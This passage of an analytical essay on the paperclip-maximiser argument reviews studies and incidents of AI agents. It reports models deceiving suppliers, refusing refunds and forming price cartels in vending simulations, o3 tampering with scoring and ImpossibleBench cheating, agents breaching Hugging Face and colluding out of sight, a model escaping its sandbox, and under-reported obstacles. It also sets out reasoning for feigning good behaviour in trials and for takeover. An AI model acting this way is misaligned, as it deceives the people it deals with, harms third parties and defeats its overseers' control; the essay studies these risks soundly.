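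The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the job once. But its worst run ended with less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs. The Decoder reports that in these runs the agent typically made a mistake about its own situation, such as believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then repeated itself endlessly or gave up. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged $2 a day, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

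These failures fit the competence objection well. An agent that doesn't know whether its own crisps have arrived won't be able to handle planning law. If it treated a supplier badly, it was most likely because it had misunderstood the situation.

### Opus 4.6 and the refund

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The simulation lasts a year, some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells each model that its main goal is to maximise profits and that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance". In tests from early 2026, the instructions also included the words "do whatever it takes".

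The balance is a proxy that leaves out everyone else's interests. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a later test of vending agents, lists Vending-Bench among several benchmarks that judge a business mainly by the money it makes. It also notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. The evidence of how the models behaved comes from their emails, notes and written reasoning.

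In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by lying. Inc. reports that the model offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and decided against it. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

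It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its prices by 40 per cent. In fact the agent had been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order after making the claim.

In another version of the test, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised its rivals into a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When a rival ran short of stock, Opus sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

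This is skilled work that depends on understanding other people. A buyer who invents a history of loyalty has to know that suppliers value loyalty and roughly how much they will pay to keep it. In its note about refunds, the model counted the money it saved at its customers' expense, so it had not simply forgotten them.

The instructions explain some of this behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reported in its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. Deception under such instructions doesn't show that a model would deceive people elsewhere, just as bluffing at poker doesn't show that a person would cheat her bank. But Anthropic also found that the model overstepped in ordinary office work. When asked to submit a code change for which it lacked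 the necessary login, it found and used another user's access token without permission.

Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, thought ordinary users were less likely to see such scheming. He told Sky News (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) that models usually go through final rounds of training and testing before release to reinforce good behaviour. Later results from released models only partly support his view.

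### Same test, different conduct

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and had stopped deceiving people, but also earned less. Better conduct doesn't by itself show greater concern for others. If the model was honest only because it expected lies to backfire, that would be like raising the estimated chance of closure in the factory example without giving harm any more weight. Honesty may not explain all of the lost income, since Anthropic's system card lists poor resistance to hostile agents among the model's weaknesses.

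The improvement didn't last. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a new model that lied about having a lower quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. Its plan for the competitor is a small example of instrumental convergence, because it sought power over a rival as a way to make money, though nobody had asked it to seek that power.

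Opus 5 is the clearest case of a model that recognised a rule and then worked around it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up products and setting minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the GPT model broke two and the Kimi model one. It paid $8.54 in refunds across six games, or about $1.42 per simulated year.

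Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lets readers compare the conduct and income of several models. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
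|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |

In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had "for months" charged prices about a fifth lower than the real ones. It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, which would save $700 on 2,000 cans.

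The prices Opus 5.5 claimed to pay were low enough to be useful but high enough to be believed. An agent that knew nothing about people might have claimed to pay ten cents. Grok 4.7 was more systematic, and when suppliers mistakenly sent the same shipment twice, it wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding such mistakes.

But the instruction to maximise profit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra was given the same task, earned the most and never lied. GPT-5.5 had also quoted only real prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, yet it went on lying to suppliers. Its restraint therefore seems to cover only some kinds of wrongdoing, as one would expect if training had taught it to avoid those kinds in particular.

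Astra's result also weakens the opposing claim that a capable profit-seeker will become ruthless, since success in this market didn't require dishonesty. Astra might have earned even more by lying, so its record suggests that it either cares about honesty or judged that lying would be bad for business. The averages are rough because they come from five or six runs per model, and Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

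The newest result complicates these findings. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as its top model, ahead of Opus 5.5 on almost every ability the company tested. But it came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, says the model spent much of the year suspecting that it was being tested. It remembered reading that the test assigned each product a reference price and a basic level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and took customers' complaints for test questions. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

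The model was right that it was in a test, and the suppliers were simulated. A model that believes this may lie because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave well because it thinks it is being graded. So the lies of Opus 4.6 and the honesty of Astra are both uncertain evidence of how these models would treat real suppliers.

### Real shops, real losses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's account of the experiment, Project Vend, describes a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. A profit maximiser would have bought the drink to sell to the customer, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind.

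The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and gave staff a 25 per cent discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed and said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Anthropic then gave the shop a newer model, revised instructions, better tools and additional AI staff, and business improved. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that these changes were made together, so nobody can say which of them helped. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tried a version of the shop in their office. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists talked it into giving away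 its whole stock.

By August 2025, AI agents were making all the business decisions for seven Andon Labs machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The full title of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers, nothing useful and fast losses.

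So models have traded unscrupulously in simulation but given in easily to customers in real shops. Part of the reason is that Claudius ran on an older, much weaker model than Opus 4.6. But real people also make requests that no simulation includes, and a model trained to be helpful tends to grant them. A model that gives away stock because customers ask nicely is giving their wishes more weight than profit. That would still make it a poor manager, but its fault is the opposite of the paperclip maximiser's.

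### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can act as a cartel without exchanging messages. Suppose two shops sell boxes of paperclips that cost them £1 each. A hundred buyers a day each want one box and will pay up to £2. They go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge £2, each makes £50 a day. If one cuts its price to £1.90, it gets every buyer and makes £90 a day until the other cuts its price too. If the price war ends at £1.10, each makes £5 a day. Two patient sellers who foresee this may both keep charging £2 without communicating, so buyers pay more than they would if the shops competed.

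In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would collude on prices. They had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market over hundreds of rounds. Each agent could see past prices and profits, and wrote notes for later use. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention making an agreement with anyone.

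The agents soon set prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions, which a business owner might think harmless, changed how far above that level the prices rose. Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that concern about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

The agents priced competently without being told to be ruthless. Any firm might tell its pricing software to maximise long-run profit. But it is harder to say that the agents knowingly disregarded the buyers. They reasoned about competitors because competitors affected profit, and had little reason to think about buyers except as a source of sales. They resemble the factory agent that never found out about the village downstream because knowing would not have changed its plan.

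In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Ryan Lin and colleagues found that agents selling several products could divide the market, each coming to dominate different goods. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Pressure from an authority, oversight and the choice of model also affected how much they colluded. The effect of model choice agrees with Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 joined cartels and Opus 5.5 refused to.

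### Better arguments, worse facts

Persuasion is one of the abilities a paperclip maximiser would need most, because people control the supply of steel. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

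This makes it less plausible that a machine would be too clumsy with people to get what its goal required from them. It doesn't show that the systems harmed anyone, because a donor may be glad to have given. We can also infer little from a system's skill at persuasion about how it would use that skill.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Accuracy, like the drinking water in the river example, was not counted in the score.

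Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which they trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Neither study shows whether the models recognised that their claims were false, so some of the inaccuracy may have been careless invention. But training reinforced whatever won over the audiences, which was enough to spread falsehoods even without deliberate deceit.

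### Cheating and admitting it

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described models that misunderstood or ignored what they were meant to do. One task was to speed up a program that trains a language model, without changing what the program did. OpenAI's o3 copied the finished reference model into place instead of doing any training. In another task, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and interfered with the clock that measured its speed.

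METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts by o3 at one set of research tasks, about 30 per cent. On a larger set of mostly simpler software tasks, it found eight cases in 1,087 attempts, or 0.7 per cent. Models could often see the scoring program in the research tasks but usually couldn't in the software tasks. This may account for much of the difference, because a scoring program is harder to exploit when the model can't see it.

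METR then asked o3 ten times whether its actions had matched the user's intentions, and all ten answers were no. Telling o3 beforehand to solve a task in the intended way had surprisingly little effect on the task where it cheated most.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models reward hack only because they misunderstand the request. But an answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model was thinking about the user's wishes as it worked. A student who copies an essay will agree the next day that it was wrong, but may not have thought much about it at the time. The evidence is stronger when a model's working notes describe the trick as a trick, as some of o3's did.

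In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered software tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed this way on 76 per cent of the problems in one version. More capable models generally cheated more. Stricter instructions sometimes greatly reduced the cheating, which suggests that some models respond to a clear prohibition even if they don't infer one from the purpose of the task.

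### Tests that borrow the paperclip maximiser's name

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested AI models for instrumental convergence. They suspected that models trained mainly by reinforcement learning on results, such as OpenAI's o1, would show more of it than models trained mainly on people's preferences. Their test, InstrumentalEval, puts models in situations where they could copy themselves, avoid being switched off or deceive an overseer. One model, told to make money, tried to copy itself.

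That is the sort of step Omohundro predicted, but the test has serious weaknesses. The situations are short written scenarios, some of which clearly point the model towards the behaviour under study, and another language model judges the answers. o1 also differs from the models it was compared with in many ways besides its training method, so we can't tell whether that method caused a difference in behaviour. And writing about copying itself is much easier for a model than doing it. The results show that some models readily produce such plans, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would carry one out.

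BioBlue, a set of tasks by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025), tests directly for maximising. It gives language models tasks in which more isn't always better. In some, the model must keep a quantity near a target, as a thermostat does, or harvest a resource slowly enough for it to grow back. In others, it must balance two objectives. After each choice, the model receives the results as simple text and chooses again, for about a hundred steps.

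The models often managed both quantities well at first, but in some runs they later began to increase one without limit and neglect the other. The instructions hadn't changed, and the models had plenty of working memory left. Pihlakas and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of a runaway maximiser.

The agents' behaviour strikingly resembles a maximiser's, but it may have a more mundane cause. The tests used small models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each task only about ten times. A language model that is shown its own last twenty moves may continue whatever pattern they form, as the vending machine agents did when they got stuck in loops. Pihlakas and colleagues also consider this explanation. A model that has lost track of its instructions can still cause the harm a maximiser would, but it isn't pursuing anything, and reminding it of the task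 may be enough to stop it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on its investigation in August, and METR published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

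Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they don't seem to have been pursuing anything the company owned for its own sake. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That makes the attack an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, because it was a means to a score.

The agents were obviously competent, but according to Breakthrough Journal they also broke their instructions, communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. An agent has no reason to hide something unless it expects somebody to object, so at least some of them probably knew fairly well what people would think. It is less clear whether any of them considered the harm to Hugging Face.

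The journal's essay is nevertheless sceptical about the episode. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then deliberately switched off its usual safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment. The essay adds that every high-profile incident has involved models in tests designed to find their limits, and calls the paperclip maximiser farcical.

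Much of this is a good reason not to expect the same from a company's chatbot, but it doesn't conflict with the worry behind the paperclip story. The maximiser needs no volition beyond choosing actions that serve its goal. The essay's explanation, that the agents learned to cheat and conceal it because cheating was rewarded, describes how a system could come to foresee people's objections and give them no weight. That explanation would be more reassuring if training rarely rewarded cheating by accident.

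OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that Astra never did. Astra did worse in an outside test of the same fault. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

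### Which of them knew?

The best evidence that AI agents can foresee harm and still disregard it comes from o3's cheating, the later models in the vending machine tests and the concealment at Hugging Face. Opus 5.5 could see the true price when it wrote the false one, and Opus 5 had identified the law that its price-fixing might break. o3's cheating is the hardest of these to excuse, because its users had asked for a working program and in some runs had told it not to cheat. The people the models deceived in the vending tests didn't exist, and the models may have known that.

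Incompetence explains the call to the FBI, the metal cubes sold at a loss and the stock given away to journalists, and probably most of the BioBlue results too. The agents in Fish's market, however, were good at setting prices. They raised them with no sign of having considered the buyers, which is closer to never looking for harm than to seeing it and carrying on.

Instructions that demanded ruthlessness partly explain what Opus 4.6 did when told to do "whatever it takes", and may explain much of what He and colleagues found. They explain less about the later vending results, because Astra made the most money under the same kind of pressure without lying. They don't explain the behaviour of o3 or the Hugging Face agents, which ignored limits in their instructions. None of these systems had a lasting goal like making paperclips. Opus 4.6 withheld a $3.50 refund to improve a bank balance that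 it had no use for after the simulated year ended.

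## Would firms, markets and regulators stop such a system early?

If a company's purchasing agent lied to real suppliers, as Opus 4.6 lied to simulated ones, the company would probably replace it once the suppliers complained. Many sceptics expect the owners of a paperclip maximiser to do the same. They accept that somebody might build one, but think its owners would find out what it was like while it was still running a stockroom, long before anyone trusted it with a steel industry.

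### Small jobs before large ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the paperclip story relies on dubious assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. They say a system has to perform reliably where little is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions, and one that took orders too literally or lacked common sense would fail at that stage.

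Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. The two writers regard this as the normal way organisations adopt technology.

They also expect market forces to play a large part in stopping such a system, since a poorly controlled one makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Regulators helped mainly by setting standards and being ready to revoke licences.

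Pinker uses the same idea to criticise the paperclip story. He says it assumes people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic" that they hand over control without testing it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and the machines.

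This is an impressive record, but people achieved it by learning from accidents. Engineers can study a boiler explosion and build a better boiler, but they couldn't do the same after an accident that killed everyone. The record is therefore most reassuring about systems whose early failures are small.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements later settled the question. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that a very large company might do enormous damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

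### What testing removes

Tests can miss simple faults. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals found the fault only after they had started using the tool.

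Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets can also fail to penalise harm that costs the owner nothing. In their historical examples, meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their modern example is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular company's product and regulators have been slow to act. The villagers downstream from the paperclip factory have the same difficulty. If they can't show where the poison came from, it costs the owner nothing, and the owner gives the agent a second factory because its paperclips are cheap.

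An agent that understands people would be harder to stop early. The robot in the example fails because it doesn't foresee that its owners will object to theft. A paperclip maximiser would foresee their objection, so it would stop at red lights and pay for what it took.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser's owners test it in a small workshop. It can make 10,000 paperclips honestly, or 12,000 by dumping acid. If it dumps acid, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out and switches it off before it makes any paperclips. If it passes the trial, it will run a factory that can make 10 million.

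- Honest in the trial: 10,000 + 10,000,000 = 10,010,000
- Dishonest in the trial: 0.9 × (12,000 + 10,000,000) = 9,010,800

The agent behaves well in the workshop. In the factory, with no promotion to come, the same gamble would give it a 90% chance of making 12 million paperclips, or 10.8 million on average, against 10 million from honest work, so it dumps the acid. The trial correctly showed how the agent behaves in trials, but this did not predict its behaviour in the factory.

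A good test record can be slightly misleading. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 30 blunder visibly, 20 behave well only while it serves their goals, and 50 are sound. Testing removes the 30 that blunder, so the share that behave well only while it serves their goals rises from 20 per cent to about 29 per cent (20 of 70).

There are still only 20 of these systems after the tests, but an owner who picks a system that passed is more likely to get one of the 20 than if she had picked at random before the tests. She is also much less likely to get a useless system.

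Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power, as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour, use other AI systems to look for deception, and limit the damage by giving each system only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing for deception is already routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives users, obeys restrictions and fakes good behaviour, and lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that recent models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them.

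This reply is better than the robot example, but it is a different argument. The robot's owners only had to watch it fail, while these developers have to find a fault that the system is trying to hide. They may get a warning from a model that is just clever enough to try deceiving them but not clever enough to succeed.

### Pauses and releases in 2026

OpenAI received several such warnings in 2026. In July, it described a model, already in use inside the company, that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it. The model also published a result on a public site after staff had told it to post its results only on an internal channel. The public project's own rules asked for publication, so the model may have followed those rules by mistake rather than disregarded the staff's instruction.

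In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. The company had given agents wide access before it understood what they would do with it.

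The company then did much of what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

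In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

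The clearest success for testing came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

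Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which outside testing had improved. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused to help people evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

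But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 omits obstacles from its reports on its own work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI published this finding and said it was investigating the cause. Poor reporting had helped to stop the previous release, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite knowing of a similar fault. A factory owner who relied on her agent's reports about the river would want to know about this fault. Bloomberg places the release in a heated contest with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut, though the timing doesn't prove that competition affected the decision.

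These events don't fit the picture of small jobs followed by large ones very well. A new model may get some of its widest access inside the company that built it, before any customer has tried it on a small job. Breakthrough Journal compares tests of this kind to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. The comparison is fair to the extent that OpenAI found faults before release. It fits the July attack less well, because that attack affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

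OpenAI stopped these systems because it could see what was wrong with them. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up money and time when tests go badly, but we can't infer from it what the company would do about a system that passed every test.

### Gans's jungle

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, offers a reason why a maximiser might restrain itself even if no inspector ever caught it. Gans uses a "jungle" model in which nobody has to trade. Everyone has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that was stronger than everyone else and always had a use for more resources would take everything.

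The AI has to become strong first, and that uses up resources. If it builds up its strength to y, it keeps

resources = ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Here f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, the integral adds up the belongings of everyone weaker than the AI, and c(y) is the amount the AI uses to reach strength y. Suppose people own 100 tonnes of steel between them, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If c(y) is 40y tonnes, each increase in strength brings in more steel than it uses, so the AI goes to y = 1 and keeps 60 tonnes. If c(y) is 100y² tonnes, the AI does best at y = 0.5, where it takes 50 tonnes, uses 25 and keeps 25. At y = 1 it would use all 100 tonnes it took.

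So far, the AI holds back only if gaining power uses a lot of resources. Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. To dominate people, a paperclip maximiser would therefore have to switch on a stronger machine whose goal was power, and that machine would take the maximiser's steel as well. The maximiser has the same control problem with the stronger machine that people have with the maximiser. It expects that switching the machine on would leave it with no paperclips, so it never does.

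The paperclip maximiser could still create research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips, because those AIs would have no power to take its steel. It would have to get all its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that it could not make people worse off.

He considers whether the maximiser could order its successor to hand over the steel. He thinks the successor could never be sure it had enough power to do its job, so it would keep gathering more and use up steel that the maximiser wanted. This is Bostrom's argument about endless recounting, applied to a case where an AI is harmed.

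The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. If an AI can make itself stronger and keep its goal, it need not fear a successor, and the model again predicts that it will take everything whenever power is easy enough to gain. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), he adds that the optimistic result also fails if the AI can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. He thought the greater risk was that a person would deliberately create an AI whose goal was power.

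Current training methods give the assumption some support, because developers don't know how to put a precise goal into a system, and a maximiser that trained its successor in the same way might not know either. But a maximiser could gain considerable power without a successor, by saving money, hiring lawyers and making suppliers depend on it. In Andon Labs' tests, one model planned to make a competitor dependent on it without building anything.

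The maximiser might also accept the risk. Suppose it has enough steel for a million paperclips. A disloyal successor would take all of it, while a loyal one would bring it the Earth's iron, enough for 10²⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would switch the successor on if it thought the chance of loyalty was better than one in 10²¹. Gans's maximiser refuses because it is certain to lose, but if there were any real doubt about losing, an agent for which no number of paperclips is enough would be hard to deter.

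### How much could it seize?

The political writer Richard Hanania, who warns that he is a complete novice on AI, argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party) that extra intelligence often brings little extra benefit. Some problems, such as 5 × 5, are too easy for it to matter, and others are too hard. For example, he thinks no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He therefore doubts that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle, as many descriptions of a takeover assume.

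Hanania thinks taking over the world may be a problem of the second sort. A chess program can practise by playing chess, but a maximiser has no copy of the world to practise on. It would need a simulation, which it could check only against a world it doesn't yet control. The number of relationships also grows faster than the number of people. Three people at a party make three pairs, and six make 15.

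The maximiser could instead take one opportunity at a time, starting with the company that owns it. But each step would be harder than the last, and delay would give people time to respond and build rival AIs. If a takeover needed ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding. Hanania suggests that a clever maximiser would recognise these obstacles and settle for making its company more efficient, which is what its owners wanted.

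Hanania's readers found a serious gap in his argument, and he accepted much of their criticism in *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"*. The maximiser doesn't have to govern people if it can kill them, and killing them takes far less understanding of politics. One reader pointed out that a driver can cross America without modelling every other driver on the road, and Hanania conceded that his appeal to complexity now seemed wrong. Another argued that a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about eleven days' thinking in a second and work on ten thousand people at once, though it would still have to build things at the normal pace.

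Killing everyone would solve only part of the maximiser's problem, because it would then have nobody to mine ore, drive lorries or mend the power station. Pinker says that without human cooperation an AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat". One of Hanania's readers had the maximiser develop capable robots first and sell them at a large profit. That order makes more sense than killing people first, and it means the maximiser would still need people for some years.

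Rival AI systems could matter as much as people in stopping such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says that events have falsified such predictions or soon will. Some AI systems have raised more money than professional canvassers, which is some evidence for the reply. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody has shown that an AI could persuade a company to act against its own interests, for example by getting a steel company to give away its mills.

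IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, discussing America and China, argues that dominance depends on the gap between rivals' AI rather than on any fixed level of ability. A country whose AI is always nearly as good as its rival's is therefore unlikely to lose its power. The same should hold for a maximiser. If its competitors have systems almost as capable as it is, they will be able to foresee and oppose a plan to corner the world's steel. If it is years ahead of everyone, it may come close to the near-absolute power that Tarsney describes.

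Having many agents isn't a safeguard if they work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face and in the vending-machine cartels. An owner who used one AI to watch another would want to be sure the two couldn't collude.

### When honest trade makes more paperclips

Suppose a maximiser will earn 10 million paperclips through honest business, but will end up with none if it tries to seize more and fails. Honest business is the better choice unless the chance of success is greater than 10 million divided by the number of paperclips it would have after a successful seizure.

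| What it tries to seize | Paperclips if it succeeds | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's stock of wire | 12 million | 83% |
| A year of the world's steel | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 200 million |
| All the Earth's iron | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

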